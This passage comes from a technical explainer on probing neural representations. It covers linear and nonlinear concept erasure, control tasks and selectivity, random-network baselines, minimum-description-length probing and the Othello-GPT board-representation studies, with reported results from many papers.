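E[L(wᵀx + c, z)] ≥ E[L(wᵀμ_z + c, z)] = E[L(wᵀμ + c, z)]

The inequality follows from Jensen's inequality, because replacing each activation by its class average can't raise the expected loss. The equality holds because the class averages coincide. The right-hand side is the loss of a constant guess, so no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess. The converse holds for logistic regression on a yes-or-no property. At the best constant guess, the gradient with respect to w is proportional to the difference between the two class averages, so if they differ, a small step along that difference lowers the loss.

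LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the smallest linear edit (in mean squared distance) that makes the class averages equal. For a yes-or-no property, with δ the difference between the class averages and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, it reduces to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

This removes one dimension, which can achieve very little. In the four invented activations above, the country texts average (+1 − 1)/2 = 0 and the others average (+3 − 3)/2 = 0, so the activations already satisfy the condition for "country". LEACE would leave them unchanged, with "country" still fully readable from p².

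The theorem's guarantee applies to convex losses. Accuracy isn't one, so the guarantee doesn't cap a linear probe's accuracy. For example, the rule "country if p is below 2" gets three of the four invented texts right. The guarantee also holds only for the data used to compute the averages. On new data, those averages are slightly off, and a linear probe may do a little better than chance.

### Testing erased activations with nonlinear probes

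Nearly all of the information about an attribute can survive linear erasure in practice. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to the outputs of four image encoders on photographs of celebrities' faces. They tested 85 pairs of attributes, each with one attribute to erase and one to preserve. They fitted LEACE on one group of people, trained the probes on a second and tested them on a third. On the fitting data, a linear probe had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On the test group, the average AUC for each encoder was between 0.538 and 0.554 with linear probes and between 0.863 and 0.903 with MLP probes.

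LEACE makes every coordinate uncorrelated with the attribute, but products of coordinates can still correlate with it. The MLP probe may therefore be computing the attribute from other facial features, so these scores don't show that the encoders had a nonlinear code for each attribute like the one in the puzzle.

Linear erasure can also make a feature that nobody meant to erase harder for a linear probe to read. In a second experiment, He and colleagues erased the presence of a chest tube from representations of chest X-rays, then probed for a collapsed lung, which the tube treats. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Erasure lowered the linear probe's AUC for a collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731, but the MLP probe's only from 0.918 to 0.897. The nonlinear gain therefore rose from 0.011 to 0.166 with the same X-rays and encoder.

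Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, tried to erase nonlinear features too. They used kernels, similarity functions that stand in for a large set of nonlinear features, such as all squares and products. They erased gender linearly in that larger space and trained a network to map the result back to ordinary word vectors. Before erasure, classifiers predicted gender with over 99% accuracy. Afterwards, classifiers built on the same kernel averaged between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel, but an MLP with one hidden layer still reached 97% for all seven kernels or kernel combinations. Even after erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier using a polynomial kernel scored 59% with the same settings but 98% with different ones.

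In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain that this happens because linear erasure inside a kernel's feature space blocks only predictors that are linear in that space. Their method instead trains an encoder to reduce a general measure of statistical dependence between the activations and the attribute, while preserving information about the main task.

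Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, also go beyond averages by looking for a projection after which the classes have the same overall distribution. On BERT representations of short biographies, their method cut an MLP probe's accuracy on gender from 99.4% to 55.9%, where always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5%. The projection kept 150 dimensions, and accuracy at predicting occupation fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. On a version of the same dataset, linear erasure with LEACE lowered occupation accuracy only from 79.3% to 78.1% after retraining the classifier. Some of the larger drop in occupation accuracy is probably unavoidable, because occupation and gender are correlated in the biographies.

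### Whether ordinary training produces such codes

The puzzle shows that a network can encode a feature that linear probes miss completely, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The layer has 64 units for eight features, so the network didn't need to put two features on one axis to save space. At least one contestant suspected that BlueDot had trained the network against a linear probe.

The contestants' attempts suggest that such codes are hard to produce by accident. One contestant trained a network to place "country" on a spherical shell within three of the 64 units, with country texts at a smaller radius. The shape formed almost perfectly, but a linear probe on the full layer had an AUC of 0.9998, and editing the shape barely changed the network's answer, because the network had kept a linear copy in the other units and was using that. The linear AUC fell to 0.574 only after the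 contestant added a linear adversary and explicit pressure to use the shell, while the network's own country AUC stayed above 0.999.

*LEACE* reports an experiment that erased part-of-speech information at every layer of the language model LLaMA-7B in turn. This raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. Ordinary language models thus seem to rely heavily on part-of-speech information in linear form, although the erased directions may have carried other useful information. An older erasure method raised the loss to 3.24 bits per byte, so the size of the effect depends partly on how much else the method damages.

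## Part-of-speech and syntax probes tested with random labels

In BlueDot's puzzle, the network's accurate answers proved that the probed layer contained "country". Grammar probes lack this kind of proof. A probe trained on nearly a million labelled words may learn the grammar from the labels, and its high score would then be weak evidence about the model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring how well a probe can learn from labels by training the same probe on a second task with random answers, which the model can't have learned.

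The experiments used ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks rather than a transformer. ELMo first turns each word's spelling into a vector, and two further layers add context from the rest of the sentence. Most of the results below come from the first of these two layers, which represents each word with 1,024 numbers.

### Building a control task

One of the real tasks was part-of-speech tagging, which gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned a tag to each word type (each distinct word in the vocabulary) and used it for every occurrence of that word. If "dog" was assigned the adjective tag, it was labeled an adjective in every sentence of the training and test data.

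ELMo's vectors can't contain these labels. To predict them, a probe must recognise the word from its vector and recall the label it learned for that word. The best possible score is roughly the share of test words that also appear in the training data. Selectivity is then

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The other real task was finding a word's grammatical parent. In "The dog chased the cat", the parent of "dog" is "chased". In the control version, each word type gets one of three rules at random: choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last. Because this task concerns pairs of words, the simplest probe was bilinear, with the score

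s(i, j) = hⱼᵀAhᵢ + b

for word j as the parent of word i. The score is linear in each vector separately, but it multiplies coordinates of one by coordinates of the other.

### Accuracy and selectivity on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang first used common default settings, with up to 1,000 hidden units and no regularisation, then chose settings that raised selectivity. Each cell gives accuracy on the real task, accuracy on the control task, and selectivity. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

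| Task | Probe | Default settings | Settings chosen for selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | Linear | 97.2 / 71.2 / 26.0 | 97.0 / 64.0 / 33.0 |
| Tags | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 / 92.8 / 4.5 | 97.2 / 80.6 / 16.6 |
| Tags | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 / 93.2 / 4.2 | 97.2 / 81.7 / 15.4 |
| Parents | Bilinear | 89.0 / 82.4 / 6.6 | 91.0 / 83.1 / 7.9 |
| Parents | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 / 93.0 / −0.7 | 90.5 / 84.3 / 6.2 |
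| Parents | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 / 92.0 / 1.9 | 92.8 / 89.8 / 3.0 |

The MLP probes beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on part-of-speech tagging, but by more than 20 points on random labels. The gain on tagging could easily come from memorising words.

The better settings for the tag probes limited the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10 and the MLP's hidden layers to ten units, so each probe predicted the tag from only ten numbers. This lowered real accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so the default probes were far larger than the task required. Even with ten hidden units, the MLPs memorised more than the linear probe. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity on tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, but it didn't reliably help.

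The MLPs' advantage on grammatical parents was larger. With settings chosen for selectivity, the MLP with two hidden layers was still the most accurate probe, at 92.8% against 91.0% for the bilinear one, though the MLP with one hidden layer fell slightly behind both. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear probe cannot recover some of the information about syntax in ELMo. That is plausible, but the most accurate probe was also the least selective of the three, so its extra accuracy may partly reflect what the probe itself learned in training. The selectivity figures for the two tasks aren't comparable, because memorising one of three rules for a word is easier than memorising one of 45 tags.

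### Linear probes can memorise too

The linear probe's 71.2% on random tags is far above guessing. For d + 1 training vectors of d numbers each, in general position (roughly, with no accidental alignments), the equations

w · xᵢ + c = yᵢ, for i = 1, …, d + 1

have as many unknowns as equations, and they have a solution for any labels yᵢ. With the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe can therefore fit any yes-or-no labeling of 4,097 examples. Beyond that point some labelings become impossible, but at first very few. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the number of labelings of N points that a linear probe can fit:

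C(N, d) = 2 · [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d) ]

In 4,096 dimensions, this amounts to about 98% of all labelings of 8,000 points and exactly half of all labelings of 8,194.

Such counts are easy to misapply to MLP probes. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) argues that a probe with ten hidden units can fit every possible labeling of at most 11 points, whereas its data contained 48 questions of the rarer class. But each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of more than 5,000 activations, so a single unit could fit any labeling of all 357 training examples. The paper acknowledges that the bound covers only the output layer. It also reports that the probe correctly classified 29 of the 48 questions when each was left out of training in turn.

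Testing on held-out data shows whether a probe has memorised particular examples, but not whether it has memorised a label for each word. "Company" occurs in both training and test sentences, so memorising its label still raises test accuracy. This is why Hewitt and Liang give every occurrence of a word the same random label.

Many recent papers instead shuffle the labels across individual examples, which is a much weaker control. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for three-way probes on 13 models and got an average accuracy of 33.2%, compared with 69% to 91% on the real labels. No probe, however large, can predict independent random labels on new examples better than chance, so a score near 33% was almost guaranteed. This kind of shuffle can reveal a leak between training and test data, but not whether the probe is too powerful.

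*Reasoning Theater* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from a similar check. Its attention probe, which combines activations from many tokens, predicted the final answers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with 87.98% accuracy, compared with 31.85% for a linear probe. After training on random labels, the attention probe did no better than chance, which the paper takes as a sign that the probe reads out information rather than computing it. But a probe that computes the answer from other features would also do no better than chance after training on random labels.

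A useful control keeps any regularity the probe might exploit and randomises the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes hidden states from a model's written reasoning, where a probe is likely to exploit a state's position in the text. One of its controls gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so a probe can learn only the success rate at each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has trained on a benchmark's questions, also requires comparing the probe with the best classifier that uses only surface differences between the two sets of texts.

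### Word identity and inflection in 25 models

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) repeated the control-task experiment on 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, and in six languages. They used the residual stream at each layer to predict a word's lemma, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. Their MLP probes had 64 hidden units, and they fitted their linear probes by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights.

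In English, linear probes predicted inflection with roughly 90% to 98% accuracy at every depth reported. But their accuracy on lemmas fell between the first and last layers of every English model, for example from 89.6% to 53.1% in BERT-Large and from 86.4% to 74.9% in Llama-3.1-8B. In the middle layers of many models, MLP probes predicted lemmas considerably more accurately than linear probes did.

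This looks like a shift from linear to nonlinear encoding, as Li and Subramani describe it. But their "linear separability gap", the MLP probe's selectivity minus the linear probe's, suggests the opposite. (An earlier version of the paper computed the gap from accuracies.) The table shows English results halfway through three models, in percentage points.

| Model | Property | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, MLP | Selectivity, linear | Selectivity, MLP | Gap |
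|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | Lemma | 73.7 | 84.3 | 14.8 | 8.8 | −6.0 |
| BERT-Large | Inflection | 97.8 | 98.1 | 52.0 | 38.6 | −13.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Lemma | 79.6 | 85.7 | 14.6 | 7.9 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Inflection | 97.4 | 97.7 | 48.2 | 41.4 | −6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Lemma | 61.0 | 90.1 | 11.7 | 9.6 | −2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Inflection | 95.9 | 95.6 | 58.9 | 64.7 | +5.8 |

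For lemmas in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the MLP gains 29.1 points of accuracy on the real labels but 31.2 on the random labels, so its gap is negative. Most gaps across models and layers were negative or near zero. Inflection in Qwen2.5-1.5B was an exception, and so was Turkish, where several model families had positive gaps, especially for lemmas. Li and Subramani conclude that, by the selectivity criterion, a linear probe can read most of the recoverable information.

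The conclusion is well supported for inflection, where the linear probes are also about as accurate as the MLPs, but much less well supported for lemmas. A word nearly always has the same lemma, so predicting lemmas, like the control task, means recognising the word and recalling its label. The control therefore can't distinguish a representation of the lemma from a representation of the word. Chinese shows the problem most clearly, because its words barely inflect and the lemma is usually the word itself. A linear probe a quarter of the way through Qwen2.5-7B predicted Chinese lemmas with 98.3% accuracy but zero selectivity.

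The small MLP is also not representative of nonlinear probes in general. It has to pass information about thousands of lemmas through 64 hidden units, and the linear probe has no such restriction. At the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the MLP scored 56.8% on lemmas, 18.1 points below the linear probe. A wide enough MLP can approximate any linear probe, so a deficit this large suggests a problem with the probe's width or training rather than with the model. At the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the MLP scored 7.5%, compared with 53.0% for the linear probe, probably because the MLP's training failed.

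### Control accuracy depends on the representation

In Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe's selectivity for inflection rises from 4.1 points at the first layer to 48.2 in the middle of the model, while its accuracy rises only from 91.2% to 97.4%. Most of the increase in selectivity comes from the control task, where the same kind of probe's accuracy falls from 87.1% to 49.2% because the word is harder to identify from the activations there.

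Hewitt and Liang found the same effect in ELMo. Linear probes predicted part-of-speech tags slightly more accurately from the first contextual layer than from the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggested that probes on the first layer may rely more on recognising the word, so that layer's higher accuracy doesn't show that it represents parts of speech better.

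Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, used the dependence as an objection to control tasks. They read parts of speech from GPT-2 with logistic regression, with an MLP, and by prompting. For prompting, they froze the model and trained only a prefix of 200 vectors to make it output the tag as its next token. They then repeated all three methods on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

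| Readout | Trained GPT-2: tags | Trained: random labels | Selectivity | Random GPT-2: tags | Random: random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

Prompting learned almost nothing by itself on the random model, where it scored 13.14% on tags, compared with 12.58% for always answering with the most common tag. Yet its selectivity on trained GPT-2 makes it appear to learn the most by itself of the three methods. Accuracy on random labels was lower on the random model than on the trained one for all three methods, so it doesn't measure only the probe's own abilities. The trained model doesn't contain the random labels, but it makes words easier to recognise, which is most of what the control task requires.

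Selectivity depends on both the probe and the representation, so comparing two probes on the same activations is safer than comparing layers or models. The first two rows differ in more than the probe, because the logistic regression received only the last layer's activations, while the MLP received a learned mixture of all layers.

### Untrained models as a baseline

Probing a network with random weights is a separate control that measures how much of a probe's score depends on training. Scores can be high even without training. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained recurrent network, and a linear probe on the output predicted part-of-speech tags with 96.3% accuracy, almost as high as on ELMo's second layer. Random layers mix information about a word and its neighbours without destroying it. Similarly, an untrained transformer gives different prompts different hidden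 states.

The result depends on which parts of the model are random. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors, which already contain a lot of information about parts of speech. Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2, and their MLP's accuracy fell to 47.89%. The first baseline measures what the trained contextual layers add, and the second measures what all of the training adds. In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021), probes for several linguistic features also scored considerably lower on untrained representations, while replacing MLP probes with linear ones reduced accuracy only slightly.

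Probes can recover some properties almost as well from an untrained network as from a trained one. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a graph transformer that designs molecules and an untrained copy of it, using the same 32,054 molecules. Probe scores for the untrained copy were within 0.036 of those for the trained network on every property. On drug-likeness, the untrained copy scored 0.581 and the trained network 0.586. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so the paper sensibly concludes that these probes can't detect what training achieved.

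*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making random networks the standard null hypothesis, so that a probe on a trained network would have to outperform probes on randomised copies of that network instead of chance. In its demonstration, a probe on a randomly initialised BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. The title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon.

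### Measuring how hard the labels are to learn

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. In their setup, a sender has both the activations and their labels, and a receiver has only the activations. Without a probe, sending n labels from K classes takes n log₂ K bits, or about 5.2 million for the tags in the ELMo experiment. A probe that predicts the labels well shortens the message, but the receiver needs the probe too, so the total must include the bits needed to send it.

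In online coding, the sender transmits the labels in blocks that end at positions t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n. The first block goes out without a probe. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, use them to encode the next block, and retrain on the larger set. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(y from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | x from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁), summed over i = 1, …, S − 1

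where θᵢ stands for the weights of the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples. Each term is the probe's loss on a block it hasn't yet seen. If the labels follow a rule that a few examples reveal, the message soon becomes cheap. Random labels stay expensive, because the probe has to encounter each word before it can predict its label. Codelength is closely related to V-information, the information that a given family of probes can use, but it also includes the cost of learning the probe from limited data.

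Voita and Titov reused the ELMo task with an MLP that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Layer 0 holds the word vectors before they incorporate any context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: random labels | Online code: real tags | Online code: random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
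| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0, the probe predicts random labels more accurately than real tags, because a word's random label never changes, while the real tag of a word like "run" depends on context, which layer 0 lacks. Measured by codelength, the real tags are still much easier to learn. This held for all ten probe designs that Voita and Titov tried on layer 0, though eight of them were more accurate on the random labels.

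A second method, variational coding, counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and removes units that take more bits to encode than they save. On layer 1, it left two hidden layers of 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 units for the random labels. It therefore finds a suitable probe size automatically, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to search for one by hand.

Codelength also separates trained from untrained models more clearly than accuracy does. For labelling phrases such as noun phrases, layer 1 of ELMo gave 86.4% accuracy and a code of 570 kilobits, compared with 77.6% and 1,081 kilobits when Voita and Titov randomised the layers above the word vectors. Coreference, the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, was an exception. The variational code was slightly longer for the trained model's second layer than for the randomised model's,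 though the online code was shorter. The method is still in use, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which updates the probe after every ten examples.

### What a selective probe may still be computing

A probe with high selectivity probably didn't get its score by storing an arbitrary label for each word. But low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe did, because an MLP that can memorise random tags may still learn the real ones from a general rule. Testing the probe on words missing from its training data would be a more direct check.

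Barez and colleagues go further and take high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. The earlier MLP probe that computed the product ab itself is a counterexample. With two hidden units, it has little capacity to memorise random labels for a large vocabulary, so it would be highly selective even though it did all of the multiplication. Its codelength would also be short, because the probe can learn the simple rule from a few examples of each combination.

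Hewitt and Liang may have seen this kind of combination in practice. Their MLP probes often mislabelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural proper nouns. The linear probes made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLPs detected signs of a plural and signs of a proper noun separately and then combined them. These MLPs had low selectivity, but a much narrower MLP could combine two features in the same way.

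Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, point out that a word's vector contains a lot of information about the words around it, so even a linear probe may learn the task from those. For instance, a word that follows "the" and precedes "of" is usually a noun. This rule doesn't help on a control task with one random label per word, so a probe that relies on it would still look selective. *Spying on your neighbors* (2020) found that BERT and GPT spread information about the identity of a sentence's subject fairly evenly across its tokens, while ELMo kept it mostly at the subject itself. Probes may therefore be able to use neighbouring words more easily in transformers than in ELMo, the model for which Hewitt and Liang designed their test. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that small probes and strong baselines help to estimate how hard a task is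 to learn from a representation, but don't reveal what linguistic structure the representation contains.

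## Othello-GPT: a nonlinear board that became linear

The best-known claim of nonlinear encoding in a transformer turned out to be based on a probe that combined two features. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on Othello moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). MLP probes could recover the whole board from its residual stream, but linear probes could not. A year later, a linear probe trained on different labels did better than the MLP probes.

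### The model and the first probes

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and all trapped discs flip to that colour. One move can therefore flip discs several squares away, and a disc may flip many times in a game.

Othello-GPT has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Its only input is the list of moves so far, and each move is a token for one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc (the four centre squares start full). Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. A copy trained without any games that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible,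 still had an error rate of only 0.02%, so memorising games doesn't explain the result.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the percentage of squares that the probes got wrong at five of the eight layers.

| Probe | Network | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Trained | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
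| MLP | Trained | 11.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| Linear | Untrained | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| MLP | Untrained | 25.5 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 26.4 |

At layer 7, the nonlinear gain is 20.5 points on the trained network and 2.5 points on the untrained one. The untrained network also preserves much of the list of moves, so the MLP probe wasn't working out the board from that list by itself. Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board appears to be essentially nonlinear.

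The linear probe's 20% error rate is worse than it looks, because linear probes recovered which squares were empty but very little about colour. The board starts with four discs and gains one per move, so on average about 34 of the 64 squares (53%) are occupied. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would get about 27% of squares wrong. Probes on the untrained network have almost exactly that error rate, probably because a square is empty if its token hasn't yet appeared, and random layers preserve this information well. The linear probe on the trained network is at best about six points better than random colour guessing, and a later study of the same model found an advantage of less than two points.

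### Changing the board by gradient descent

To test whether the model uses the information that the MLP probe found, Li and colleagues edited the activations. They chose a position, picked one square, and set a new state for it, such as black instead of white. They then ran gradient descent as in training a probe, but kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activations:

x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

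Here p is the MLP probe, B′ the altered board, L the cross-entropy loss and α the step size. They made the edit at the last token, let the next layer run, edited its output too, and repeated this through the final layer. An edit at a single layer would probably have failed, because later layers can draw on copies of the original board that the edit didn't touch.

The starting layer also mattered. When edits began very early, the probe couldn't yet decode the board reliably from the activations being changed. Edits that began only in the last layers changed the board decoded by the probe, but left the model too few layers to adjust its predicted moves.

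To test the edits, Li and colleagues counted the legal moves on the altered board, N, and took the model's N most likely moves. They then counted the illegal moves the model included and the legal ones it missed. Over 1,000 positions from legal play, editing reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have memorised the right moves for those boards, so the results are strong evidence that its predictions depend on the information that the MLP probe reads.

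### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Researchers disagreed about how to interpret the failed linear probe and the successful edits. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes two opposing predictions. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, expected that the MLP probe was doing computation on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who had co-written the 2022 paper, expected the representation itself to be nonlinear.

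Nanda found the decisive clue in one neuron in layer 5. It seemed to fire when square D1 was white and E2 was black on odd-numbered moves, and when the colors were reversed on even-numbered moves. Black normally makes the odd-numbered moves, so in both cases D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds a disc of the player to move. If the next square on that diagonal is empty, this pattern makes it a legal move.

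The relation between the two ways of labelling a disc is a product. Let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Let r be +1 for a disc of the player to move ("mine"), −1 for an opponent's disc ("yours") and 0 for an empty square. Let c be +1 for black, −1 for white and 0 for empty. Then

c = r · t

If the residual stream holds r along one direction and t along another, absolute colour is the same kind of target as the product ab in the earlier example. The same formula with two hidden units computes it, and correctly gives 0 for an empty square. Nanda suggested that the original MLP probe had learned something like this.

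The formula also explains why linear probes failed so badly. c equals r when black is to move and −r when white is to move. The best direction for reading absolute colour on black's turns is therefore the opposite of the best direction on white's turns, and a single linear probe trained on both cannot match both. When Nanda trained separate linear probes on odd and even moves, each was nearly perfect, and their directions were close to opposite.

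A linear probe can still do slightly better than chance. Each move adds one disc and turns over at least one of the opponent's, so it increases the mover's lead by at least three discs. The player who has just moved therefore tends to have more discs on the board, and a probe that can decode whose turn it is can predict that colour.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) repeated the comparison on Othello-GPT with squares labelled mine, yours or empty. At their best layers, linear probes for absolute colour reached 75.0% accuracy, MLP probes for absolute colour 98.7%, and linear probes for relative colour 99.6%. The relative-colour probes got about one square wrong in every four boards, compared with nearly one per board for the MLP probes.

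They could also edit the board by adding a vector:

x′ = x + α · d

where d is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at the chosen square. The table gives the average number of errors in the predicted moves.

| Edit | No intervention | Gradient descent through an MLP probe | Adding a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Empty a square | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

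The simpler method worked as well as gradient descent for flipping discs and somewhat better for emptying squares. Nanda and colleagues still had to add the vector at several layers to change the predictions. They suggest this is because later layers still use information written before the edit, or because the model repairs the change. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also changed predicted moves with linear edits at certain layers, and reports that the board generally becomes easier to read linearly at later layers in the deeper models.

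### Evidence that the model computes relative colour

Several findings suggest that the model computes with relative colour, and that it is not just a convenient label for researchers. A move's legality depends only on which squares are mine, yours or empty, so the model can use one set of rules for both players instead of the separate rules for black and white that absolute colour would require. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

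The neurons that detect legal moves provide more detailed evidence. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted each neuron with a small decision tree, in which each path had at most four yes-or-no questions. These could be about which squares were mine, yours or empty, the latest move, and the discs it flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

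Singh and colleagues then silenced the neurons associated with one line of discs that can make a move legal. For squares outside the central 4×4 block, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases when that line made the move legal, but in only 0.8% of cases when another line did. The neurons therefore have the effect their trees describe, though the low success rate suggests that the model can reach the same prediction in other ways.

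The model also doesn't always need the whole board. From about move 30, it often had all the legal moves right before the layer where Nanda and colleagues' probes first read every square correctly, possibly because most empty squares are legal moves late in the game and a simpler rule may be enough. Edits still worked then, reducing the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112, so the board is probably one of several sources the model uses to predict late moves.

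### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A high probe score may come from information that is obvious from the input. Since a disc's colour often remains what it was when a player placed it, a probe could score well on the board without the model having computed a single flip. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, published in October, proposed measuring such scores against two reference points. The floor is the best possible prediction from a restricted description of the input, and the ceiling is the best possible prediction from the full input. For a target T, a restricted description O and the full input I, they are

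floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Each is a share of the variance in T. The difference between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe scores 0 if it only matches the simple description, 1 if it is perfect, and below 0 if it does worse. For categories such as black, white and empty, Garg uses accuracy instead of explained variance. The ceiling for Othello is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. The floors are estimates from decoders trained on the restricted descriptions, so a better decoder could raise them.

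Garg tested three descriptions, each adding to the one before. The third includes who placed each disc and when, but ignores flips. The headroom above it therefore measures how well a probe recovers the effect of flips.

| Labels | Information behind the floor | Floor | Headroom recovered, linear probe | Headroom recovered, MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Square and move number | 0.62 | 33% | 72% |
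| Black, white, empty | Also the last four moves | 0.66 | 24% | 68% |
| Black, white, empty | Also who placed each disc and when | 0.80 | −30% | 45% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Also who placed each disc and when | 0.81 | 92% | 92% |

On absolute colour, the linear probe's accuracy was 0.745, below the floor of 0.80. Garg concludes that disc placement alone accounts for this score. The probe may recover even less than that, because identifying the empty squares and guessing each disc's colour at random would give about 0.73. The negative value doesn't mean that the activations lack information about flips, since the linear probe for relative colour recovers 92% of the headroom from the same model. The measure depends on both the probe and its labels, so a low value may reflect a poor choice of either.

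This floor is stricter than the untrained-network baseline. In the 2022 experiments, MLP probes on the untrained network were about 74% accurate, roughly six points below the accuracy of labeling each disc by who placed it. A probe could therefore beat the untrained network without recovering any information about flips.

### Why the newer MLP probe did worse

Garg's MLP probe reached an accuracy of 0.892 on absolute colour, while Li and colleagues' reached 0.983 on the same trained model. Garg attributes the difference to limited training data, as the newer probes had only about 4,700 positions per square. Garg therefore notes that the results are lower bounds. The two studies also used different MLP designs and selected different layers.

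In Garg's study, MLP probes with the same design and the same amount of data reached 0.985 on relative colour, almost equal to the linear probe's 0.986. So 4,700 positions were enough to train an MLP of this size when the target was linearly encoded, but apparently not enough for it to learn how relative colour combines with the turn. The nonlinear gain in this study is about 15 points on absolute colour and none on relative colour.

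The result for absolute colour therefore depends heavily on how much data the probe receives. With Li and colleagues' accuracy and Garg's floor, an MLP probe would recover about 91% of the headroom instead of 45%. This calculation is rough because the two studies used different test positions, but it suggests that most of the gap between 45% and 92% comes from the difficulty of learning a product from limited data rather than from information missing in the model. Codelength, which takes into account how hard the labels are to learn, would probably show the same difference.

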